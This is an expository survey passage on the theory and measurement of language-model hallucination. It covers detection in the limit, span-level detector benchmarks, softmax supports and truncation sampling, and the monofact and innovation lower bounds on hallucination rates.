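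The labels are essential to detection. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that is given pairs of strings and told that exactly one string in each pair is true, but not which one. In one example, the two candidates for the true language K are A = {a₁, a₂, ...} and B = {b₁, b₂, ...}, which have no string in common. One string known to be true would be enough to identify K, but the pairs {a₁, b₁}, {a₂, b₂}, ... fit both candidates. If a model's output set is A, its outputs are either all true or all false, and no detector could determine which from these pairs.

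A developer might want more than a provisional verdict. In *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026) require a generator to certify at some point that its whole output set is valid. The generator may do so only if every candidate language that fits the examples so far contains that set.

In the integer collection, a generator that can output only positive integers could issue a certificate immediately, because every candidate contains them. A generator that can output every integer could never do so, even if K is ℤ, because some Lₙ always fits the examples. Building a model that one can certify is therefore easier than judging an arbitrary model, but the certifiable model has less breadth. Mansouri and colleagues show that certification remains impossible for some collections even if the learner can ask whether strings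 of its choice belong to K.

### What working detectors decide

Detectors in practical use judge a particular answer rather than a model as a whole. They usually take the question and some evidence along with the answer, and decide whether the answer or some part of it is wrong. Some give one verdict for a whole response, some check each factual claim separately, and others mark *spans*, the words or phrases that are wrong. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers evaluate such detectors, explicitly treats hallucination as a property of an output and the evidence available for judging it, rather than of a model.

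*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) compared seven detectors on 6,461 examples from six datasets in which people had marked the hallucinated spans. The tasks included answering questions, summarising documents, translating and writing biographies. Each detector received the response and a reference text to check it against. Where a dataset had no reference text, GPT-5 retrieved one.

Huang and Lane scored the detectors by F1, which combines the proportion of what the detector flagged that people also marked with the proportion of what people marked that the detector also flagged. A perfect score is 1. The table gives span-level scores for three of the detectors, first averaged over the six tasks and then separately for three of the datasets.

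| Detector | Average over tasks | RAGTruth questions | FaithBench summaries | Mu-SHROOM questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned on RAGTruth | 0.518 | 0.865 | 0.323 | 0.435 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted to find errors | 0.498 | 0.603 | 0.387 | 0.642 |
| PsiloQA, fine-tuned on synthetic errors | 0.239 | 0.072 | 0.225 | 0.556 |

The Llama detector had the best average, mostly because it did very well on data like its training data. GPT-5-mini was more consistent, and it had the highest average, 0.691, when the detectors only had to pick out the sentences that contained errors. PsiloQA flagged far too much on datasets where hallucinations were rare. Huang and Lane attribute this to its training set, in which 96% of the examples contained a hallucination.

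Part of the reason for an F1 as low as about 0.5 is that people disagree about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov measured this disagreement on the 154 English examples in Mu-SHROOM by treating one annotator's markings as a prediction and comparing them with the majority of the other annotators. The average score was 0.288 when the spans had to match exactly and 0.653 when overlapping characters counted. GPT-5-mini's 0.642 on Mu-SHROOM is therefore close to the agreement among people, although the comparison is rough because Huang and Lane counted tokens instead of characters.

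GPT-5-mini's markings overlapped with 74.9% of the 10,066 spans that people had marked across all the datasets. Huang and Lane then used GPT-5.4 to classify the spans that GPT-5-mini had missed entirely, and it attributed 64% of them to mistakes in the human labels. No experts checked that classification, so the figure is only approximate, but it suggests that the positive theorem's assumption of correct labels is a significant problem.

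### Does the impossibility carry over to practice?

Karbasi and colleagues leave out prompts and assume that every statement is clearly true or false. They defend this simple setting by arguing that a task that is impossible there gets no easier in a realistic one. That argument is good if the realistic setting includes the simple one as a special case and gives the detector no extra help.

Their two simplifications seem to meet the first condition. One can treat a prompt and its response as a single string, and let K be the set of acceptable pairs. If there is only one possible prompt, this is the original game, so a detector that could handle prompts in general could also win the game without prompts. Similarly, a detector that could handle vague statements would also have to work when there were none. Karbasi and colleagues say that the result also holds when the examples are drawn at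 random instead of being ordered by an adversary. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) traces this random setting back to Angluin.

The argument is much weaker on the second condition, because real detectors get extra help. Many learn from labelled errors, and all seven in *SHAM-Bench* had a reference text. Some can also read the language model's internal states, such as the small classifiers, called probes, in *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for detecting hallucinations. Its evaluation measured how often a detector gave a higher score to a randomly chosen response with a hallucination than to one without, so guessing would give 50%. Across three tasks, the probes scored between 76.5% and 88.0%, while fine-tuned text classifiers that didn't use internal states scored between 49.0% and 81.6%. The model in the detection game is just a set of strings,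 so it has no internal states for a detector to read.

Prior knowledge can also help, because any finite list of candidates allows identification, and therefore detection. The impossibility applies only to a detector that can't narrow the possibilities to a finite list and must judge every possible output. None of the evaluations above required judging every possible output, and a detector that was right about 99% of the answers people received would be very useful even if it could never judge the model as a whole.

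The theorem does apply to the more ambitious claim that one could establish a model's complete reliability by comparing it with a growing body of true text. For most infinite collections, no method can guarantee even that its verdicts will eventually be right. Showing that a chatbot is not completely reliable is often easy, because seeing it produce one sentence that you know to be false is enough to establish that G ⊄ K.

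## Models that give every string some probability

The last step of most language models' computation gives every string a probability above zero, including false ones. Their supports are therefore certain to contain falsehoods, even if no one has seen the models produce any. This means that all of these models hallucinate under the support definition. One reply is that the programs that run chatbots usually discard the least likely tokens before drawing one. This shrinks the support, but it can remove true strings and leave false ones.

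### Why no string has probability zero

At each step, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens of thousands of tokens. These scores, called *logits*, can be any real numbers. A function called *softmax* turns them into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / (the sum of exp(z_u) over all tokens u)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and exp(z) is e raised to the power z. Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that this step is convenient because the network can output any scores, and softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1.

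Suppose only three tokens could follow "The capital of Australia is": "Canberra" with a logit of 5, "Sydney" with 4 and "Tuesday" with −3. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 73%, 27% and 0.02%. Lowering the logit of "Tuesday" to −30 would make its probability far smaller but not zero, because exp(z) is positive for every z. The probability of a whole string is a product of finitely many such probabilities, including one for the end marker, so it is also positive. A computer may round an extremely small probability to zero, but then which strings have positive probability depends on how the machine stores numbers, not on what the model has learned.

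Training also discourages probabilities near zero. For each token of the training text, the model incurs a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave that token. The penalty is about 0.7 if p is 50% and 6.9 if p is 0.1%, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. When it is unclear which words could come next, the safest way to avoid a large penalty is to give all of them some probability. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) describes the result as a mixture of the true distribution of human text, which has most of the weight, and a nearly uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary.

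### One verdict for every model

A model that gives every string some probability hallucinates under the support definition if at least one string is false, as Kalai and Vempala pointed out before proving a lower bound on the hallucination rate. The model also has full breadth, because its support contains every string.

The definition therefore can't rank these models. A network with random parameters, before any training, has the same support as the best chatbot built on the same vocabulary. The generation error that Kalavasis and colleagues use equals 1 however many examples the algorithm receives, so it can't measure improvement. Unless K might be the set of all strings, detecting whether the whole model hallucinates is also trivial, because a detector can answer "hallucinates" without looking at any examples.

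The theorems about validity and breadth still hold, since a softmax model has breadth and lacks validity. The objection applies when someone uses the definition outside the theory to compare real models.

### Cutting off the tail

The reply about discarding tokens starts from a practical problem. The many tokens with very low probabilities form the *tail* of the distribution. Drawing any particular one of them is unlikely, but a long text offers many chances. If the tail has a total probability of 0.1% at each step, the chance of drawing at least one tail token in 500 steps is

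1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Aboulalaâ works with a tail of 3%, which makes at least one such token practically certain.

A tail token may leave the text true, for example if it is an unusual synonym or starts a true but rarely mentioned detail. But a bad one can affect everything after it, because the model computes each later probability from the text so far. Hewitt and colleagues give an extreme example with a much simpler model that predicts each word from the previous four. When they mixed a uniform distribution into its predictions, the text turned into nonsense as soon as a word came from outside the sequences the model had learned.

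*Truncation* prevents such draws. At each step the program chooses an allowed set A of tokens, gives every other token probability zero, and divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1 again. The common methods differ in how they choose A:

- Greedy decoding keeps only the most likely token, so for a given prompt the support is a single string.
- Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens.
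- Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, starts from the most likely token and adds the next most likely until their total probability reaches p.
- Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's probability. As *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) explains, this makes the allowed set small when the model is confident and larger when it isn't.

The *temperature* is a number T by which the program divides every logit before applying softmax. A T below 1 makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely, but no token's probability reaches zero. By convention, a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding.

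Truncation is part of ordinary use. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) lists the recommended settings for the Qwen3 family of models as a temperature of 0.6, a p of 0.95 and a k of 20. With these settings, at most 20 tokens have positive probability at each step, so most strings are impossible. The reply is therefore correct about such systems if "the model" means both the network and the program that draws the tokens.

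Truncation doesn't make the support definition much more useful, though. With top-k, the allowed set always contains k tokens, even where only one makes sense. Aboulalaâ gives the example of "The capital of France is", where a fixed k keeps k − 1 implausible candidates. A model that must keep 20 tokens at every step will almost certainly be able to produce some falsehood, whatever it has learned. Top-p and min-p can reduce the allowed set to one token, but the support still contains a falsehood if they allow a wrong token at even one step of any text the model could produce, and a long text has many steps.

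Usually no one can list the new support to check it, either. In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) treat the possible outputs as a tree that branches wherever more than one token survives truncation. Exploring every branch would produce exactly the support. They note that this can be infeasible, and their method explores only the more probable branches. With two allowed tokens at each of 100 steps, there are already 2¹⁰⁰ possible texts, or about 10³⁰.

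### Rare truths and likely falsehoods

A small example shows how truncation affects which true and false answers a model can give. Suppose the prompt is "Name a prime number between 20 and 30" and every answer is a single token. The model assigns a probability of 60% to 23, 25% to 27, 8% to 21 and 5% to 29, and the remaining 2% is spread over thousands of other tokens. Only 23 and 29 are correct.

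| Decoding method | Answers still possible | Chance of a wrong answer | Correct answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | All tokens | 35.0% | None |
| Temperature 0.5, no truncation | All tokens | 16.0% | None |
| Greedy | 23 | 0% | 29 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 23, 27 | 29.4% | 29 |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 23, 27, 21 | 35.5% | 29 |
| Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 | 23, 27, 21, 29 | 33.7% | None |

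Top-p makes this model slightly less accurate than no truncation, because it discards a correct answer with a probability of 5% and wrong answers with a combined probability of only 2%. The most likely wrong answer, 27, remains possible under every method except greedy decoding. Greedy decoding does well only because the most likely answer happens to be correct. If 23 and 27 swapped probabilities, it would answer "27" every time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts errors by more than half but doesn't change the support, so it makes no difference under the support definition.

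Real models lose truths in the same way. Hewitt and colleagues report that when a document began with "Donald", GPT-2 large, an early language model, gave "Trump" a probability of 0.96 as the next word. Top-p with p = 0.95 therefore removed every other continuation. The support of a system with this setting would lack every true text that begins with the name of the computer scientist Donald Knuth. After "The", top-p allowed more than ten thousand words.

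Truncation can be guaranteed to remove every token that could not really come next, but only under a strong assumption. Suppose the model never gives a token less than 90% of its true probability, meaning its probability in human text. Then the tokens that could really come next have a total of at least 90% under the model, which leaves at most 10% for all the others, so keeping only tokens above 10% removes the others. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) proves in general that if the model underestimates the logarithm of a true probability by at most δ, a threshold of 1 − exp(−δ) is high enough. The threshold rises quickly as the model gets worse. If the model can give a token as little as half its true probability, the threshold is 50%, and at most one token can exceed it.

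Even then, the guarantee concerns what people write, not what is true. People do write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so "Sydney" belongs to the support of human text, and the theorem gives no reason for a threshold to remove it. There is also no guarantee that a threshold keeps every word that could come next. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a word's true probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, so only the whole vocabulary is certain to contain all of those words.

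Truncation cuts off a model's unlikely answers, so it is least able to remove falsehoods that the model produces with high certainty. *HACK* (2025) measures certainty by generating several answers to the same question and checking how much they differ in meaning. The models produced some hallucinations with high certainty, and the Mistral models produced more of these at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

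### How much decoding changes accuracy

Greedy decoding never draws from the tail, so its errors are the ones that would remain if truncation removed every unlikely token. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that a small model answering questions about images had a hallucination rate of 42% with top-k, 36% with top-p and 34% with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding was the most accurate, but even without sampling, about a third of the answers contained a hallucination.

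Temperature can have a negligible effect on how well models recall obscure facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 for four models on 1,094 questions, with all other settings unchanged. No model's share of completely answered questions changed by more than 0.46 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, answered 15.81% of the questions completely at temperature 0 and 16.00% at temperature 1.

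Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested faithfulness to supplied documents rather than recall. Roig, of the company Kamiwaza AI, asked 35 open-weight models questions about sets of documents at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Some questions concerned people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer was a fabrication. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, and the least fabrication in 47%.

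Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. The figures don't support this well, because they compare temperature 0 with the best of three other settings. If temperature had no effect, each of the four settings would be best about a quarter of the time, so 47% is slightly favourable to temperature 0. The evidence against temperature 0 is stronger for long documents, where it made models fall into endless repetition much more often. Temperature had little effect on accuracy. With the shortest documents, a model's best and worst temperatures typically differed by about 2 percentage points, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70.

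Unlikely tokens may matter more in long chains of reasoning, where one bad step can spoil the rest. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) found that sampling where the model has low confidence adds little variety and increases the risk of choosing a wrong token. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) found that the tokens that trigger failure in mathematical reasoning include some that were the model's most likely choice. The trigger was an unlikely token at a point where the model was almost certain of a different one in only six cases. Removing such draws would therefore have prevented few of the failures, but the low count doesn't show that they are harmless, because they are rare by definition.

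### What sampling can establish

If nobody can list a model's support, generating many outputs can still show that some strings are in it, since a single occurrence is proof. But no number of samples can prove that a string is outside the support.

If a model produces a string with probability s, the chance that the string never appears in n independent samples is (1 − s)ⁿ. For n = 1,000, this is 5% when s is about 0.3%. So if a string doesn't appear in 1,000 samples, we can be 95% confident only that its probability is at most about 0.3%. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, calculate the same bound for 8,192 samples and get about 0.037%. The bound is roughly 3/n, so it never reaches zero.

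A false string with a probability of one in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples, but a widely used system would produce it about a hundred times in a million conversations.

If the logits are available, one can calculate the probability of a particular string directly, without sampling. But people usually want to know whether a model can express a certain fact, which can be worded in many ways. Samples can reveal wordings that nobody thought to check.

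### True answers missing from a thousand samples

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that a model seems to have learned but almost never produces. They gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about who someone married, who made a product, which label released a musician's work, and who wrote a book. For each question, they generated one answer by greedy decoding and another 1,000 at a temperature of 1. A language model then judged whether each answer matched the known one.

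Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe to test what a model had learned without relying on what it produced. The probe estimates whether a proposed answer is correct from the model's internal state as it processes the question and answer. They trained it on questions separate from the test questions. They count a model as having perfect knowledge of an answer if the probe scores every correct candidate above every wrong one. If the samples didn't include the known answer, they added it to the candidates by hand.

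On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of the questions, the probe nevertheless ranked the true answer above every wrong one. The share was 7.2% under a stricter test that also required the model to give the known answer a probability below 1%.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero, although the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second. If each answer were a single token, min-p with a fraction of 0.1 would remove every answer with a probability below 0.076, so it would keep "BMW" and remove both correct answers.

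Without truncation, the missing answers are still in the support, so the models omit nothing if omission means zero probability. Someone who asked one of these questions a thousand times and got only wrong answers would reasonably disagree. The absence of correct answers from the samples also reduced accuracy considerably. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly on average, and choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%. The same method would have reached 32.0% if the true answer had always been among the candidates.

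It is less certain that the models "know" these answers. The correct answer came from a database while the other candidates came from the model, so the probe might score it higher for reasons unrelated to its truth, such as the form of the name. If a model produced only a few different wrong answers, the correct one could also rank first by chance. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of perfect knowledge is sensitive to labelling errors and that they didn't test larger models. The finding that the correct answers were missing from the samples doesn't depend on the probe.

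### Support with a threshold

Since a probability can be positive but too small to matter in practice, some researchers use a threshold above zero. Wu and colleagues consider a question accessible to a model if the total probability of all correct responses, after applying the temperature and any truncation, is above some ε greater than zero. Because they can't observe this total directly, they also define the model's *empirical support* as the set of questions for which at least one of n sampled responses is correct.

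The empirical support is a set of questions rather than strings, and it measures breadth rather than hallucination. It also depends on chance and on n, the number of responses. A question with a success probability of 0.1% per response has about a 63% chance of entering the empirical support after 1,000 responses and about 87% after 2,048.

Even so, it can show changes that the exact support would not show. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards responses a program can verify as correct. One comparison used 433 short factual questions and up to 2,048 responses to each. A model with 1.5 billion parameters produced at least one correct answer to 101 of the questions before this training and to 78 afterwards, losing 26 and gaining 3. Without truncation, both versions could produce every correct answer. Wu and colleagues used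 top-p, however, so some of the lost answers may have become impossible and others only rare, and the samples can't show which.

A similar definition, under which a model hallucinates if it gives some false string a probability above ε, would miss a model that spreads its probability over many falsehoods. If a model produced each of a trillion falsehoods with a probability of one in a trillion, and ε were one in a billion, it would not count as hallucinating even though everything it produced was false. Wu and colleagues avoid the corresponding problem for correct answers by adding up the probabilities of those answers before applying the threshold. Doing the same for false strings gives the hallucination rate, and the test becomes whether that rate exceeds ε.

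## From whether a model can err to how often it does

A test of whether the hallucination rate exceeds some threshold is only useful if we know roughly what rate to expect. Kalai and Vempala proved a lower bound on the rate that depends mainly on how many of the facts in the training data appear exactly once.

Their setting favours the model. The training documents are drawn independently at random from a fixed source, each contains at most one fact, and none contains a falsehood. The setting has no prompts, though Kalai and colleagues later extended the framework to include them.

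### Facts that follow no rule

Kalai and Vempala distinguish *systematic* facts from *arbitrary* ones. A systematic fact, such as 572 < 120,523, follows from a rule, so a model that has learned the rule can produce the fact without having seen it. An arbitrary fact does not follow from anything else in the data. Their example is a sentence about what a certain Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch, where, on which day and why. The bound applies only to arbitrary facts.

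A finite sample of documents will usually leave out some of these facts. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next document from the same source states a fact absent from the training data. Nobody can observe it directly, but the Good–Turing estimate, a method from the 1950s, approximates it well. The estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of documents, n. Kalai and Vempala call such facts *monofacts*.

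Suppose ten documents each state one of five facts. One fact appears four times, another three times, and the other three once each. The monofact share is 3/10, so we should expect about 30% of further documents to state something new. This is because, if we remove one document at a time, its fact is missing from the other nine only when it is one of the three monofacts. The estimate is unreliable with only ten documents, but its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of documents.

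### Calibration

The bound also depends on how well the model's probabilities match the source. A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala adapt this idea to models that generate text. They group together all the statements to which the model gives the same or nearly the same probability. The model is calibrated if, in every group, that probability equals the average probability of the group's statements in the source.

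*Miscalibration* is the total variation distance between the model and a version of the source in which every statement has its group's average probability. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Calibration is a weak requirement. A model identical to the source is calibrated, but so is a model that gives every plausible statement the same probability, whether the statement is true or false. The second model is like a forecaster who forecasts the yearly average chance of rain every day.

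The probabilities here are for whole statements, not individual tokens, because there are many ways to word the same fact. Kalai and Vempala note that old models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated token by token but mostly produced gibberish.

### The bound

In its simplest form, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

rate ≥ monofact share − miscalibration − 300 × |facts| / |possible hallucinations| − 7/√n

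The third term is 300 times the ratio of arbitrary facts to plausible falsehoods of the relevant kind. The last term allows for error in the Good–Turing estimate.

Suppose half of the documents state a monofact, the model is perfectly calibrated, there are a million falsehoods for every fact, and n is 1,000,000. Then the hallucination rate is at least

0.5 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007 = 0.4927

or about 49%. If the miscalibration is 0.4 instead, the bound falls to

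0.5 − 0.4 − 0.0003 − 0.007 = 0.0927

or about 9%. If it is 0.5, the right-hand side is negative and the bound tells us nothing.

The proof has three steps. First, the Good–Turing estimate implies that about half of the source's probability belongs to statements the model has not seen. Second, a calibrated model must also give unseen statements about half of its probability. Third, almost all unseen statements are false and nothing in the data indicates which are true, so nearly all of that half goes to falsehoods.

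The last step needs two assumptions. *Sparsity* means that falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. *Regularity* means that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability in the source. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version that allows some unseen statements to be more likely than average by a limited factor, and this factor multiplies the third term.

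No general bound could be much higher. Suppose a model picks one of the training facts at random half the time and an unseen statement at random the other half. In the example with a million documents, its miscalibration is at most about 0.007 with 99% probability, and it hallucinates at most half the time.

A model that only repeats training facts never hallucinates, but in the same example the bound implies that its miscalibration is almost certainly at least 0.49. Kalai and Vempala therefore warn against reading their theorem as a proof that hallucination is inevitable. Developers can lower the hallucination rate after the initial training if they accept worse calibration. Kalai and Vempala cite GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which became less calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after the later stages of training. This evidence is suggestive, but calibration on an exam differs from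 calibration as the theorem defines it.

The bound also differs between kinds of fact. If half of all posts about lunches state something that no other post does, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. But most published articles appear in many reference lists and indexes, so few of them are monofacts. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why models invent citations, which is one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause.

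### Testing the prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on data in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. They first used records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Their models generated each entry from only the one before it, so they could easily join the start of one true record to the end of another.

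In Miao and Kearns's experiment, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50% as the monofact share rose from 0% to 100%. For a perfectly calibrated model trained on 10,000 records that are all monofacts, the lower bound would be about 93%, if falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. The models with monofact shares near 100% must therefore have been badly calibrated, and Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the monofact share. They treat the bound as a guide to which quantities matter, because the exact relationship varied with the type of model and the data.

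They then trained four small language models, two from the T5 family and two versions of GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again, the models hallucinated less when there were fewer monofacts. They also deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating some training examples. With a monofact share of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training cut the smallest T5 model's hallucination rate by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed near its level before the repetition, but would have kept improving slowly without it.

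The same late repetition made both GPT-2 models hallucinate more. Repeating examples at the start of training reduced their hallucination by 8–10%, but repeating them at both stages helped none of the four models. Adding miscalibration therefore does not reliably reduce hallucination.

This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a lower bound on the hallucination rate. Miscalibration makes a low rate possible but does not cause one. For example, a model that always produces the same falsehood is about as miscalibrated as possible, and its hallucination rate is 100%.

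Private training may be a practical example. *Differential privacy* adds noise during training to limit what a model can learn from any one piece of data. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on recent Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same topics. For topics in AI, an automated checker judged 37.7% of the model's claims correct after ordinary training and 31.6% after the stricter of two forms of private training. Private training also spread the probability of the next token over more candidates. The privately trained model learned fewer rare facts, and it often wrote false ones in their place instead of leaving them out.

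### Where the truth set comes from

The framework does not start with a separate truth set. If q is the distribution from which the documents come, Kalai and Vempala take the facts to be the statements in the support of q, so that

K = supp(q)

and every other statement is a hallucination. The support definition compares the model's support with the truth set, but here the truth set is itself a support, that of the source.

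Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that this leaves the framework with no notion of truth based on what a statement means. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a fact is whatever Wikipedia contains. If an article gives the wrong year for a battle, a model that repeats that year is stating a fact in this sense, and a model that gives the correct year is hallucinating if Wikipedia doesn't contain it.

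Kalai and Vempala say that they make this simplification only for convenience, and that choosing the set of facts independently of the source would give the same results with more notation. That seems right for the lower bound, because a falsehood in the training data only gives the model another way to err. But anyone who measures a hallucination rate still has to choose between the two truth sets, and the choice could change the rate considerably if the source has many errors.

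### Probability on unseen statements

Because a model can lower its hallucination rate by giving up calibration, Das and Srivastava looked for a simpler property that makes hallucination unavoidable. They say a model *innovates* if it assigns any probability to statements absent from its training data.

Every model that hallucinates also innovates, since all the training statements are true and any falsehood must therefore be new. The converse holds with high probability under two assumptions: sparsity, and the part of regularity that makes all unseen statements equally likely to be true. Let m be the largest possible number of facts, and |U| the number of unseen statements. If a model innovates, it hallucinates with a probability of at least

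1 − m/|U|

The proof needs only one unseen statement that the model can produce. At most m of the |U| unseen statements are true, and all are equally likely to be, so the chance that this one is true is at most m/|U|. If it is false, the model hallucinates. With 1,000 facts and a billion unseen statements, an innovating model therefore hallucinates with a probability of at least 99.9999%. This probability reflects uncertainty about which statements are true, given the training data, and does not measure how often the model errs.

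As a yes-or-no test, innovation has the same weakness as the support definition. Every model with a softmax step gives some probability to unseen statements, so every such model innovates. The more informative result concerns the *innovation rate*, the total probability of unseen statements under the model. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − m/(δ|U|))

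If δ is 1% and the other numbers stay the same, the factor in brackets is 0.9999. A model that produces unseen statements 20% of the time would then have a hallucination rate of at least 19.998%.

A second bound holds with the higher probability of 1 − m/|U|, but guarantees only that the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate divided by m + 1. The proof has two cases. If the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of it falls on falsehoods because few of those statements are true. If the model concentrates its probability on a few, it has no way to select the true ones.

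Neither bound depends on calibration, so being miscalibrated doesn't help a model unless it also produces fewer new statements. More data doesn't help either if the innovation rate stays the same. Kalai and Vempala's corresponding bound, under the same two assumptions, has an error term that grows with the number of documents, so it had left open whether a large enough training set could remove the problem.

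All of this assumes that nothing distinguishes true unseen statements from false ones, which is reasonable for statements about what someone had for lunch but wrong for arithmetic. Das and Srivastava tried to test a case in between, using about 2,350 customer reviews and simple models that predicted each word from up to six previous words. The share of generated texts that were new closely tracked the share that a person and four language models judged to be hallucinations. But the judges only decided whether a text could pass as a review, which tests fluency more than truth.

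Scientific discovery is a harder case for the assumption, because a discovery is by definition a true statement that is absent from the training data. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, note that discovery is essentially impossible in the original framework, where each unseen statement has only a tiny chance of being true. They add a *frontier* of candidate statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle. If the candidates a model produces have a 50% chance of being true on average, it makes one discovery for every frontier hallucination, compared with one for every four hallucinations if the chance is 20%.

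Uzunoglu and colleagues then trained language models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and changes to DNA sequences with specified effects. They counted a proposal as a discovery if it exactly matched a target published after the model's training data ended. Training sets with more monofacts led to more discoveries in both fields. So monofacts, which raise the lower bound on hallucination, also seem to help models find new truths. Someone who chose training data only to minimise the hallucination rate might lose discoveries without noticing.

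### Measuring breadth by density

Generation in the limit has no probability distribution over outputs, so researchers there must measure frequency differently. They began by measuring breadth. Kleinberg and Wei put the strings of K in a fixed order and measure what share of the first N strings the algorithm ever outputs, as N grows.

This share may never approach a single value. For example, a set that contains only the 11th to the 100th string, the 1,001st to the 10,000th, and so on covers 90% of the first 100 strings, 9% of the first 1,000 and about 91% of the first 10,000. Its *upper density*, the highest value that the share keeps approaching, is 10/11. Its *lower density*, the lowest such value, is 1/11. The lower density is the stricter measure of breadth.

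No algorithm can guarantee a density above 1/2, even if it knows K. At each step the adversary can show the first string in K that neither side has used. Strings that the adversary showed first don't count toward the algorithm's density, so the algorithm gets at most half of the strings in K.

The algorithm of Kleinberg and Mullainathan can do much worse. Let the strings be the positive integers. The first candidate language contains all of them, and each later candidate Pₙ contains the numbers from 1 to n and all the powers of 2. Suppose K is the set of all positive integers, and the adversary mostly shows powers of 2, showing the next number that isn't a power of 2 only at every tenth step. The algorithm always chooses the smallest candidate that fits the examples, so after the first few steps it outputs only powers of 2. Their share of the integers from 1 to N shrinks to zero as N grows,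 so both densities are zero.

A better algorithm for this collection outputs a new power of 2 except when the adversary shows a new number that isn't a power of 2. The algorithm then outputs the smallest number that isn't a power of 2 and that neither side has used. If K is some Pₙ, this exception happens only finitely many times, so the algorithm makes finitely many errors. If K contains every positive integer, the exception happens infinitely often, and the algorithm outputs at least half of the numbers.

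Kleinberg and Wei solved the general problem, which is much harder. For every countable collection, their algorithm makes only finitely many errors, and its outputs have lower density at least 1/8 in K. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* raised this bound to 1/2, the best possible value. It also showed that if an adversary reveals only a part of K with lower density a, the outputs have lower density at least a/2.

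These densities count everything the algorithm outputs over an infinite run, so they don't guarantee much breadth at any one time. Kleinberg and Wei show that if an algorithm must also name the candidate language it is generating from, and that language must eventually lie inside K, then for some collections it must keep returning to languages of arbitrarily small density. A chatbot whose training has ended is more like one moment of such a run than the whole run.

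### Deadlines and occasional errors

Density also counts a string fully even if the algorithm takes a billion steps to output it. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) sets a deadline for each string. The strings have a fixed order of preference, such as simpler proofs before longer ones. The nth string of K counts only if the algorithm outputs it by a certain step.

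The algorithm that replies to new numbers would then fail. Suppose the deadline for the number n is step n², and the adversary shows numbers other than powers of 2 only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. By step 1,000,000, the deadlines for the first 1,000 numbers have passed. The algorithm has replied only six times, so it has output at most 16 of those numbers, including the 10 powers of 2.

Ganju and colleagues proved that, for some collections, any algorithm that eventually stops making errors has a timely lower density of zero in the worst case, however generous the deadlines are. The adversary can always make K look like a much smaller language for long enough, and an algorithm that must stop making errors has to behave as if the smaller language were K.

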